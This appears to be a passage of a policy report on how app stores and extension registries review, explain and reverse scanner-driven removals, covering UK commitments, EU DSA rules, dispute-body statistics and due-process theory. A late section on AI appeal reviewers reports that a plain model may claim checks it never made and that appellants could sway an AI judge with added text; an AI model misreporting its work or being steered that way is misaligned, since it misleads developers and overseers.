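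The slowest reviews matter most to a developer with a flagged app. Google says its average review takes less than a day, but most apps that pass the automated screening probably need little human attention, which lowers the average. Google also says it reviews millions of apps and updates a month, so the slowest 1% must include at least 20,000 reviews a month. Many of these could be reviews of apps that its tools have flagged.

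The CMA also refused to set deadlines for appeals, because appeals depend on the facts of each case and often require more information from the developer. This is a good argument against a fixed deadline for every appeal, but a much weaker one against a target for most appeals. Google had already set and met such a target in Europe, and the CMA could have asked for a similar promise in the UK.

Apple's figure for appeals completed within 60 days sets a low standard by comparison. If the board took 59 days to restore a solo developer's only app, Apple could count the appeal as completed on time, although the developer might have lost two months of new customers.

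### The figures that are still missing

The CMA announced the plan in *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) and said it would monitor how many apps the companies rejected, how many developers appealed and what happened to complaints. Much of this information will reach the public late. Google's first UK report, due by 30 September 2026, only had to cover submissions, rejections and suspensions between April and June. Google doesn't have to publish the number of appeals, or the share it reversed, until 31 March 2027. Apple's first UK figures are due by the same date.

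The CMA should already have some of the data. Apple agreed to provide its UK figures for the second half of 2025, including appeals and overturned decisions, by the end of May, and both Apple and Google were due to send the CMA confidential reports by the end of September. The CMA promised a public update before the end of 2026, but its page on mobile platforms listed none in late November. By early December, neither appeal figures from the first reports nor a copy of Google's report had appeared publicly. Some developers may have seen Google's report, because Google had promised to notify them by email or through the Play Console.

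Apple has promised that the 2027 figures will include the number of UK rejections and the number it overturned on appeal. Outsiders could use these to calculate the minimum share of rejections that were wrong, which could be more informative than the reversal rates that platforms usually publish.

Google's figures may be harder to use in this way. Its appeal reviewers can reduce a penalty even when they agree that the app broke the rules, and its commitments don't specify whether it will count this as a reversal. If it does, some reversals won't indicate false positives. Google could solve this by publishing the results of the two steps separately.

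Neither Apple nor Google has promised a separate UK figure for closed accounts. Apple publishes worldwide figures for appeals over closed accounts, but neither company's UK report will show how many developers got their accounts back.

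## The European Union's rules on reasons, complaints and outside review

European Union law requires many of the things that Apple and Google voluntarily promised the CMA. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of laws, lists it as in force. It covers online services from social networks to app stores, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

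Suppose a developer in Portugal offers a photo-backup app through a large app store. A scanner flags the app as spyware because it uploads pictures to a server, and the store removes it. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the developer's rights begin when the store removes the app, not when the scanner flags it.

### What the store has to tell the developer

Article 17 requires the store to send a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law at issue and how to challenge the decision. The store must also disclose in it whether it used automated means to find the app or to decide what to do about it.

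The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and clear enough for the developer to challenge the decision. If the store explains that the photo uploads were the problem, the developer can answer that backup apps upload photos. But the Act doesn't require the store to name the scanner, say how often it is wrong or identify the suspicious code.

The store must also say, where relevant, whether it acted on a report of illegal content. It names the person who reported the app only if that is strictly necessary.

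Article 17's duty to give reasons has few exceptions. It does not apply if the store lacks the developer's contact details, if an authority ordered the removal, or if the item is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. There is no general exception for malware, so it is hard to see how Google's policy of removing malicious Chrome extensions without notice complies when the developer is in the EU. The phrase "reasonably possible" limits what a notice must contain, so Google could argue that it may leave out details that would help an attacker, but the phrase does not excuse sending no notice at all.

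A hold that hides a skill seems to count as a restriction, because it affects the skill's visibility. A "suspicious" label may not count if anyone can still find and install the skill, unless the registry also ranks it lower. The article doesn't mention a refusal to publish a new app, so a developer whose first submission fails review has a weaker claim to a statement of reasons.

### The free complaint

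Under Article 20, the developer has at least six months to complain to the store, electronically and free of charge. The same right covers closed accounts and blocked earnings. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the app broke no rule, the store must reverse its decision "without undue delay". Either way, it must give the developer a reasoned answer.

The store can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. This protection is limited, because software could still draft every answer for an employee to approve. The original removal can be fully automatic, and the Act doesn't require the store to hear from the developer first.

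Article 20 requires the store to act in a "timely" manner but sets no specific deadline, and it doesn't require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Google has promised UK developers a new reviewer, which goes further than the text of the EU law.

### A ruling that does not bind

The developer can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. Article 21 doesn't seem to require an internal complaint first, and the developer can go to court at any stage.

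The outside body charges the developer nothing or a nominal fee. If the developer wins, the store pays the body's fees and the developer's reasonable expenses. A developer who loses has to pay the store's costs only if they clearly acted in bad faith. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case.

This body decides who is right, unlike the mediator UK developers can request. The store can't refuse to take part just because it thinks its evidence is clear, but it can refuse if a dispute about the same app on the same grounds has already been resolved. The body's main weakness is that its rulings aren't binding, so the store can ignore them, although the Act requires both sides to engage in good faith.

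It may also be hard to find a dispute settlement body that understands software. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies, and the Irish regulator added another in June 2026, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026). Several specialise in social media. An app developer would most likely choose Platform Control in Germany, which was due to cover all very large platforms from May 2026, or the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, which handles breaches of platforms' terms in general. None of the nine lists malware analysis among its areas of expertise.

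The Act requires dispute settlement bodies to have the "necessary" expertise. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that this leaves each national regulator to decide what is necessary. CCIA's members have an interest in limiting outside review, but the concern is reasonable for software, because someone who can judge whether a post is hateful may not be able to tell whether an app steals photos.

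App developers have hardly tested the system, judging by how few outside disputes Apple reports.

### Suspension for too many bad complaints

Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must first warn the person and consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, how serious the misuse is and, if possible, what the person intended.

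The platform itself judges whether complaints about it are unfounded. A developer with 20 apps that all trigger the same false positive might file 20 similar complaints and lose every one. Those complaints shouldn't count as manifestly unfounded if the developer has a plausible argument, but a reviewer who trusts the scanner may not find it plausible.

Maynard counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints at very large platforms in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of them, or 92%. It reported about 7 million complaints in the same period, which is fewer than five per suspension even if the suspended users filed them all. Either YouTube suspends users after very few complaints, or its two totals count different things, for instance because the complaint total excludes complaints it refused to process.

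### Whether a small registry has to comply

Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from the rules on complaints, outside disputes and suspensions. The EU generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Very large platforms, which the Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, are not exempt, however few people they employ.

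The exemption doesn't cover Article 17, so a skill registry with six employees would have to give a developer a statement of reasons but wouldn't have to offer an appeal. It would also have to explain its moderation in its terms and provide a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. A developer in Astorino's position, locked out of the marketplace's contact page, could have used such a contact.

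Microsoft and Google are far too big for the exemption, so it doesn't cover their extension stores. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists Play among its designated services, but not the Chrome Web Store. Developers of Chrome extensions should have the same rights to be given reasons and to complain, but the published totals for very large platforms don't include them.

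It is unclear whether the Act covers free community registries run by non-profit foundations, such as PyPI or Open VSX, because it applies to services that companies normally provide for payment, though the payment doesn't have to come from the user. If Open VSX is covered and isn't exempt, its one-sentence refusal of an appeal in May 2026 probably didn't meet the duty to give a developer in the EU a reasoned decision. A registry based outside the EU has to comply if it has a significant number of users in the EU or targets people there, so ClawHub could be covered wherever it is based, depending on its size and how it operates.

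### What business users get in addition

The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects anyone who uses a service, including a hobbyist who publishes a free extension. The 2019 platform-to-business regulation (P2B) protects only people and companies that offer goods or services to consumers as a business. It covers app stores, but it might not cover a marketplace that serves only professional programmers.

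P2B also requires platforms to give reasons for restrictions and, unless they are small, to run an internal complaint system. Apple took about four days on average to process such complaints in the year to July 2025. Platforms must name mediators and normally give 15 days' notice before changing their terms.

The most useful addition for developers is that a platform must send its reasons at least 30 days before ending its service to them entirely, unless, for example, the law requires it to act sooner or the developer has repeatedly broken the rules. Under the DSA, the reasons can arrive on the day the account closes. Thirty days might be enough to find and correct a false positive. But if no exception applied, a real attacker would also get those 30 days, so the platform would need to block the dangerous app in the meantime.

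In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing P2B as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the proposal treats P2B as superseded by the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. The law firm Kennedys, in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, describes the package's repeals as consolidation rather than a withdrawal of protection. But Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act relies on P2B for some of its definitions, so legislators would have to amend the Digital Markets Act first.

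They had apparently not adopted the repeal by early December 2026. The last step listed in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* is an advisory committee's opinion from March. On 29 June the Council adopted a separate proposal with a similar name, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports.

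If the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation is repealed, developers will still be entitled to reasons and able to file complaints under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA has no equivalent to the 30 days' notice, so whether developers keep it depends on the final law. EU developers who lose before Apple's App Review Board can also ask for mediation, as Apple's *Mediation in the EU under the DMA* describes. Apple ties this mediation to the Digital Markets Act, so it could continue after P2B is repealed.

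### Decisions made entirely by software

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can also help some developers. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right belongs to individuals, not companies, and applies only when the processing involves personal data.

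A scan of the backup app's code might not involve personal data, but an automatic ban based on the developer's identity, payment details and past violations clearly would. Losing an account would also significantly affect a developer who earns a living from the app, though perhaps not a hobbyist. ClawHub's automatic action against publishers comes closer to a fully automated decision than a removal at Apple, which says that people make all its final decisions.

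The right has exceptions. A platform can automate a decision if this is necessary for its contract with the developer or the developer has explicitly consented. But it must then let the developer explain their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The GDPR does not exempt small companies from this duty, so a solo developer may be able to demand human review from a registry that is too small to be covered by the DSA's complaint rules.

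The rules are less clear when an employee nominally approves a scanner's verdict. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. A developer could argue that a scanner's verdict is also an automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA scores people, while a malware scanner judges code. The Digital Omnibus would also amend the GDPR, according to the proposal's full title in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

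### What the EU-wide figures count

By Maynard's count, very large platforms decided about 45.3 million internal complaints with known outcomes in the second half of 2025, and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the same period, 85.5% of them against the platform.

These totals come from a personal blog that compiled the platforms' own reports. Official figures are only a rough check because they cover other periods. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the Act began to apply. The Commission published this on 17 February, but the first reports on a common EU template were not due until the end of that month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports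 Under New DSA Rules*. The blog's higher rate may therefore partly reflect a new way of counting.

The 39% also excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. The overall rate would be 28% if Google rejected all of those complaints and 56% if it accepted them all.

Hardly any of this concerns software. TikTok accounts for about a third of the 45 million, and most of the rest come from other social platforms. Three shopping services (SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon) received about 7% of the complaints but account for roughly 16% of the reversals, because they reversed between 67% and 94% of their contested decisions. These reversals may not all be corrections of mistakes, since a shop may restore a listing once the seller supplies a missing document.

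By comparison, Apple received 1,652 complaints of every kind in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Google Play is also a small part of Google's DSA caseload, at least for reports of illegal content. In the first half of 2025, Google received 2,263 such reports about Play, two-thirds of them about copyright, and 741,820 about YouTube. The EU-wide reversal rate would probably be much the same whether app stores had reversed all of the decisions they received complaints about or none of them.

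### Wins by default

The 85.5% figure for outside disputes is even easier to misread, because in many of them nobody examined the disputed item. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest dispute bodies, covers six social media platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform suspended an account, the last post that broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default.

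Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of cases, but four-fifths of those wins were default decisions. They won 59% of the cases in which the centre saw the content.

Even the 59% mostly concerns alleged false negatives, because about three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted the platform to remove somebody else's post. The centre agreed with them 63% of the time. For removed content, the closest equivalent to a removed app, it disagreed with the platform in 52% of nearly 600 cases. For suspended accounts, the rate was about 35%, from fewer than 150 cases.

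Commission figures show that outside bodies overturned 52% of platforms' decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, a rate similar to the one for removed content. This figure may exclude defaults. RTÉ reported that more than three-quarters of the decisions in the centre's first report went against platforms, about two-thirds of those by default. Without the defaults, users would have won about half the time, which is close to the Commission's figure.

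Other bodies also decide many cases without the evidence. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on User Rights, a German body that employs two of the paper's authors. In cases where User Rights expected the platform to hand over restricted content, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, almost always in the complainant's favour.

A default doesn't show whether the platform was right or wrong. Evidence can be missing for reasons that have little to do with the dispute. YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, and the two later agreed on a way to share it. An Austrian body said the complex process of connecting platforms to its system hindered cooperation in about 44%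 of its admissible cases.

Meta's failure to supply evidence is harder to excuse. It provided the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 Facebook and Instagram suspension disputes that the centre was ready to consider. Without that content, an outside reviewer cannot check whether Meta's original decisions were right.

Software has an advantage here, because the developer usually still has the flagged version. The developer of the backup app could send that version directly to the dispute body, and the store would only need to confirm by the file's hash that it was the one removed. The body might still need the store's scan results to understand the accusation, but it could at least test whether the app sends photos anywhere it shouldn't.

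### How often platforms follow the rulings

User Rights found that platforms handled the disputed content in line with its conclusions in 64.9% of cases. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which are easy to comply with. Eder and colleagues therefore also give the share of complainants who got what they wanted, because they won and the platform complied or because the platform gave in early. That share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% across Meta's platforms.

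Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Most of the cases were about hate speech that the platforms had left up. The Act requires platforms to publish the share of outside decisions they carry out, which should eventually allow a better comparison.

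For the backup app's developer, whether the store complies with a ruling matters more than the chance of winning. If the store ignores a default ruling, the app will stay out of the store, although the developer might use a well-reasoned ruling as support in court.

### Whether the rates prove poor moderation

Eder and colleagues cite the high share of rulings against platforms as evidence that platforms need outside correction. Maynard calls the internal reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". Neither figure shows that platforms get 39% or 85% of all their decisions wrong.

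TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of about 15.4 million complaints, or roughly 7.1 million. In the same half-year it removed about 112 million items in the EU, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. Even if every reversal had restored one of those items, TikTok would have conceded mistakes in only about 6% of its removals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, as with any reversal figure.

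Outside disputes are even less typical. Users filed about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided, and those who persist that far may have unusually strong cases. Dispute bodies also have some reason to favour users, since platforms generally pay the fees and people are more likely to bring cases to a body where they expect to win. The Act tries to limit this by forbidding bodies to link their members' pay to the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe might instead be biased towards Meta. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that it started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The centre's many rulings against Meta suggest that the grant hasn't made it lenient.

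Still, the figures show a serious problem. Platforms reversed about 17.7 million decisions in six months, and many of those reversals must be admissions of error. Outsiders who examined removed posts disagreed with the platform about half the time, usually on the basis of the platform's own rules. Even if moderation is mostly accurate, it can wrong millions of people, so an easy way to correct mistakes is valuable.

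A low reversal rate wouldn't prove that a platform's original decisions were good. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided, but it also issued most of the suspensions for unfounded complaints. Its low rate could mean that its original decisions were good, that it receives many hopeless complaints or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

An app store could estimate how often its scanner's removals are mistaken by having independent analysts examine a random sample of removed apps, including those whose developers never complained. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest services to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but it doesn't specify this method.

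## How much process a flagged developer is owed

The Digital Services Act gives developers a fixed list of rights, but it doesn't apply everywhere or settle how much a platform ought to do for a developer it has flagged. Some want stronger rights for each accused person, some put users' safety first, and some doubt that individual appeals can make a large automated system fair.

### Rights, safety and systems

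In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) examined American government agencies whose software ended people's welfare benefits or kept them off planes. She argued that a hearing does little for someone who doesn't know the reasons for the computer's decision, or whose case goes to an official who assumes the computer is right. Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. She also wanted officials to learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and to explain in detail how far they had relied on that answer. Such an explanation might have shown whether Microsoft's reviewers had independent evidence against Material Theme or were only repeating the scanner's results.

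*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge AI decisions. The right would supplement system-wide regulation.

The Santa Clara Principles, which a coalition of civil-society groups revised in 2020 and 2021, turn similar ideas into instructions for online platforms. A platform should tell a user which item it acted against, which clause of its rules the item broke and how it found the item. The notice should stay accessible after an account closes, and people who had no part in the original decision should decide any appeal. Apple, Google and GitHub endorsed an earlier, less detailed version.

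On the view that users come first, a platform should remove a suspicious item immediately, hear the developer later and reveal as little as possible about how it found the item. The case for this comes mainly from platforms' own policies, such as Google's practice of removing malicious Chrome extensions without notice and withholding the details. Malware can do its damage quickly. The malicious Cyberhaven update was active for about 25 hours, so a store that gave the developer a day to reply would have exposed users for nearly all of that time. A platform can also reverse a mistaken removal but not the theft of a password.

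In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) rejects the comparison between platforms and courts that underlies much of the argument for individual rights. Douek argues that the key decisions happen "upstream of any individual case". For example, a company chooses how sensitive to make its scanner, and correcting mistakes one at a time doesn't change that choice. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) had already argued that mistakes are unavoidable, so platforms have to choose which kinds to prefer and how many to accept.

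ClawHub's new labels offer some support for this view. They distinguish what a skill can do from what its author intends, which reduced an ambiguity affecting more than 25,000 "suspicious" skills, far more than OpenClaw could have resolved through appeals. But different labels would not have helped Astorino, because he needed someone to review his extension again.

Audits can also fail to reduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how many cases a higher court sent back. An audit will also miss a mistake if the auditors and the scanner misapply a rule in the same way.

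### What the Supreme Court balanced

American courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the government owes someone. A judge considers the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards. The judge weighs these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

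According to Citron, Judge Richard Posner describes the test as minimising the combined cost of mistakes and procedures. Let *r* be the amount by which an extra step reduces the chance of a wrongful decision, *L* the loss that such a decision causes, and *c* the cost of the step, including any harm from delay. The step is worthwhile if:

*rL* > *c*

Eldridge received disability benefits until the government concluded that he had recovered. He argued that it should have held a hearing before it stopped paying him. The Court disagreed, partly because he would receive full back payments if he won later, and partly because the decision depended on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. But the procedure already required the agency to tell him its provisional conclusion, summarise its evidence and let him reply in writing. The ruling therefore supports acting before a full hearing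 but gives little support to acting without an explanation.

Even with back payments, waiting could do serious harm. A final decision could take more than a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had faced foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also argued about reversal rates. Eldridge's supporters cited 58.6%, the rate for cases that reached a hearing. The government cited 3.3%, which covered all decisions to deny benefits and left out mistakes that a quicker internal review had corrected. The Court treated neither figure as decisive, because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been wrong. Apple's P2B figures have the same problem.

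Citron argues that the test undervalues procedures for checking software. Hiring an expert to find out why a program reached the wrong answer is expensive in a single case, but fixing the fault benefits every later case at almost no extra cost. If the fault would otherwise affect *n* people, the condition becomes *nrL* > *c*. If an investigation costs $2,000 and is certain to find the fault, and a wrongful flag costs each developer $500, the investigation isn't worthwhile for one developer, but it is if the same scanner rule would wrongly flag at least four others.

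This brings individual rights closer to Douek's concerns, because a platform can discover a fault in its scanner through an appeal. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes a similar point about government AI. The platform gets this benefit only if its appeal reviewers tell the people who maintain the scanner what they learn.

### Applying a government test to private companies

The US Constitution doesn't require Apple or Microsoft to follow *Mathews*, and their contracts may reserve wide powers to remove software, as Microsoft's did in the Material Theme case. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes contracts that draw people into automated adjudication, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights. This argument applies better to a solo developer whose income depends on one store than to a large company with its own lawyers.

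The test can still guide platforms. A company that makes millions of decisions also has to choose between tolerating more mistakes and paying for better procedures, and losing an account can hurt a developer as much as losing a benefit.

But some differences suggest that platforms should offer more protection than the Court required. Judges weighed the interests in Eldridge's case, whereas a platform weighs its own costs against a developer's losses, so it will probably spend too little on preventing mistakes. The Court could also rely on back payments to make up for benefits stopped by mistake, but a platform can't give a developer the customers who installed a competitor's app during the dispute.

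Other differences favour the platform. If the government had wrongly kept paying Eldridge, it would mainly have lost money, but a platform that leaves malware up harms people outside the dispute. A banned attacker can also return under a new name, which is much harder for somebody claiming disability benefits.

### Labels, removals and closed accounts

A warning label usually does the least harm, because people can still install the item. Mistaken labels may be common, but checking all of ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills in advance, at 20 minutes each, would take about 8,500 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. The registry can reduce the harm with less work by wording the label carefully, showing developers the finding and offering a rescan. A label that accuses the developer of malice does more damage, so a person should check it first.

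Removal cuts off new users and often income. How much the platform should do beforehand depends on the accusation. If an app has a misleading description, delaying removal by a few days harms hardly anyone, so the platform can send a warning first, as Google does for minor violations by Chrome extensions. If the app may be spyware, an immediate hold seems justified, but the platform should then review it quickly. The Supreme Court treated the possible length of a wrongful loss as an important factor, and a two-day hold harms a developer far less than a two-month hold.

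Closing an account also removes unflagged items and may lock the developer out of the appeal form. The decision to close an account usually depends on a judgement about the person. A scanner can find a password stealer in a file, but its result doesn't show whether the developer wrote it, included it by accident or was hacked. The developer's explanation is therefore especially valuable, and the platform can usually wait for it because a hold on the developer's items already protects users.

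The extra work seems manageable for a large company. Spending another half-hour on each of the 193,035 developer accounts that Apple closed in 2025 would occupy about 54 people for a year, and Apple could start with the accounts that had an app in the store.

### Whether reasons help attackers

Detailed reasons could plausibly help attackers evade detection, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared evasion before and after a platform began giving fuller reasons. ClawHub would be a good place for such a study because OpenClaw has released scan results for almost every public skill.

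Clawsy shows that a developer who knows what triggered a scanner can move that content out of the package, and an attacker could do the same deliberately. Withholding the reason for a flag might not prevent this, though, since anyone can run ClawScan on a skill before uploading it.

The risk also depends on what the platform reveals. An attacker already knows that their extension copies passwords, so telling them this reveals only that the platform has detected it. An honest developer may not know why the scanner flagged their extension and needs this information to reply. Compared with that information, the scanner's exact threshold would help an attacker much more and most honest developers much less. A platform could therefore describe the suspicious behaviour and identify the file without explaining how its detector works. An attacker could still upload many variants and learn from each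 rejection, but limits on new accounts would slow this down.

Even supporters of individual rights accept some secrecy. The Santa Clara Principles let a platform withhold notice in cases of spam, phishing and malware if its rules state these exceptions. The malware exception works badly for software, because a developer who contests a malware flag is disputing whether the item is malware. It would be better for platforms to withhold details only when the evidence is strong, such as an exact match with known malware.

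Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. Citron points out that officials may study the failure when a terrorist gets past the US government's No Fly system, but probably won't when the system mistakes a four-year-old for a terrorist. A company that investigates only the malware its scanner missed will similarly tend to make the scanner stricter. Citron discusses a proposal to let an independent board with security clearance examine both kinds of error. Software platforms could show an outside examiner the evidence they can't safely show the developer.

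### Whether the wronged are likelier to appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, assumes that people who lose a case often have information about whether the court made a mistake. If they mainly appeal the mistaken rulings, a higher court can correct many mistakes while rehearing only a fraction of cases. This may cost less than improving every trial.

A reviewer finds mistakes more efficiently through appeals than through random checks only if wronged developers are more likely to appeal than attackers. In the invented registry with 2,930 flags, 68% of the flags were wrong, so a reviewer who checked flags at random would examine about 1.5 for each mistake found. The reviewer needed only 1.2 appeals per mistake when mostly wronged developers appealed, but 3.9 when mostly attackers did.

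Recent evidence doesn't settle whether that is true. In a theoretical paper, Agarwal and colleagues expect users to appeal obvious mistakes more often than other mistakes. Apple's low restoration rate could mean that most of the developers who appealed were guilty, or that Apple rarely admits a mistake. In Europe, the results of disputes taken outside the platform come from the very few users who persist that far.

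Shavell's argument is also weaker for platforms than for courts. Going to court costs money, which discourages people who expect to lose, but a fraudster can fill in an appeal form for free. Developers also may not know whether a flag is correct. A developer who doesn't know that an attacker has hidden malicious code in a dependency may appeal against a correct flag, and a developer who receives no reasons may accept a mistaken flag. Giving developers better reasons for flags would therefore make their appeals more informative.

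Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions because adjudicators want to avoid a reversal. That threat can't influence a scanner directly, so reversals have to hurt the company that runs it. They can do so through bad publicity or through the fees that European platforms pay when they lose an outside dispute.

Appeals can't reveal mistakes that nobody contests, so platforms need random audits as well. But appeals can expose a widespread fault sooner. Suppose the platform in Agarwal and colleagues' example eventually reversed 150,000 of its million removals. It would pass its 3% limit after the first 30,000 reversals, a fifth of the total, so it would know early that it had missed its target. European law doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance.

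### Whether an AI model could decide appeals

A model could review an appeal within minutes, which would matter to a developer who is losing customers every day. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, describes models that summarise evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations based on a platform's policies. It also describes a system in which one model acts as prosecutor, another as defender and a third as judge. According to the survey, this improves decisions on ambiguous content.

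Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, report more detailed results from appeals by sellers on a large shopping platform. After one human reviewer rejected each appeal, a second investigated further and upheld or overturned the rejection. A plain language model matched the second reviewer's decision in 70.8% of cases.

Du and colleagues explain that second reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had made an additional check, such as whether an invoice was genuine. A plain model can't make these checks but may write as if it had, for instance by asserting that a document appears authentic. The researchers therefore built a system around the checks reviewers had recorded in past cases, and let it request more information instead of guessing. Agreement rose to 87.5%, and to 95.8% when the system could also consult similar cases. In live use it reached 96.3%.

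These results are promising, but agreement with human reviewers doesn't prove that the decisions were right. Agreement can also be easy to achieve when reviewers reject nearly every appeal. A program that rejected every appeal against an app removal in 2025 would have matched Apple's decisions about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues report that their system reinstated nobody wrongly. That protects the platform and its customers, but an honest seller also needs to know how many deserving appeals the system refused or delayed.

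The ability to request missing evidence could be especially useful in software disputes. On the first day, a model could have requested Astorino's source code and a version without the suspect dependency.

An AI judge would still need protection against manipulation, because the accused person writes the appeal. The tests of how agents choose tools showed how much one added sentence can sway a model. The judge should also be a different model from the one that raised the flag, so that it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

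Citron argued that agencies should not automate decisions in which people can plead extenuating circumstances that software can't anticipate. She was writing about programs with fixed rules. Current models can follow an explanation that no programmer foresaw, but they may still be unable to verify it. A platform could reasonably let a model correct a mistaken warning label or request documents, while a person makes any final decision to close an account. European law already forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

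### The developer who uploaded an illegal dataset

In 2025 Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, an independent app developer, for storing child sexual abuse material. The files were illegal, but Russo did not know what they contained, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (2025).

Russo was developing an app that detects sexual images on a user's device. To test it, he unpacked a public research dataset called NudeNet in his Google Drive. On 31 July he lost access to the Gmail account he had used for 14 years and to the Google services that ran his apps and handled their advertising. He appealed the same day and explained where the images came from. Google rejected this appeal and a second one.

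He also reported the dataset to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the charity says it found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors, about one in a thousand of the more than 700,000 images in the dataset. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and the website hosting it removed it after hearing from the charity.

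Google reinstated Russo about four months after the suspension, and only after 404 Media asked about the case. A spokesperson said the review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

Google was right to block the files immediately, and a short freeze on the account would have been defensible. But protecting children didn't require Google to keep Russo out of his account for months after he had named the dataset. The penalty may even lead other developers who find illegal images to delete them quietly instead of reporting them. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it, yet 404 Media knew of nobody else whose report had led to the dataset's removal.

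Russo had several protections that supporters of individual rights want, including a notice, a reason and two chances to explain himself. These protections failed because Google did not act on his explanation. Citron's requirement that reviewers justify their reliance on a computer's finding might have helped, since a reviewer would have had to say why an illegal file showed that Russo meant harm.

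Better planning might have helped too, as Douek's approach suggests. In 2023 Stanford researchers had found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used AI training dataset. Google could therefore have expected researchers to sometimes upload such images unknowingly, and written a procedure for these cases. But an audit would have revealed the problem only if it examined the penalty as well as the flag, because auditors who checked only whether the files were illegal would have recorded Google's decision as correct.

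The *Mathews* test favours more process in this case. Russo lost his email and the means to run his business, and illegal files in a public dataset are weak evidence of the intentions of the person who downloaded it. Checking whether his files matched NudeNet would have been a small burden on Google compared with his loss. However, the Supreme Court said that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and developers like Russo may be rare among the people Google suspends for such material. Google could keep its ordinary review short but send an appeal to a specialist when it contains a specific explanation that someone can check.
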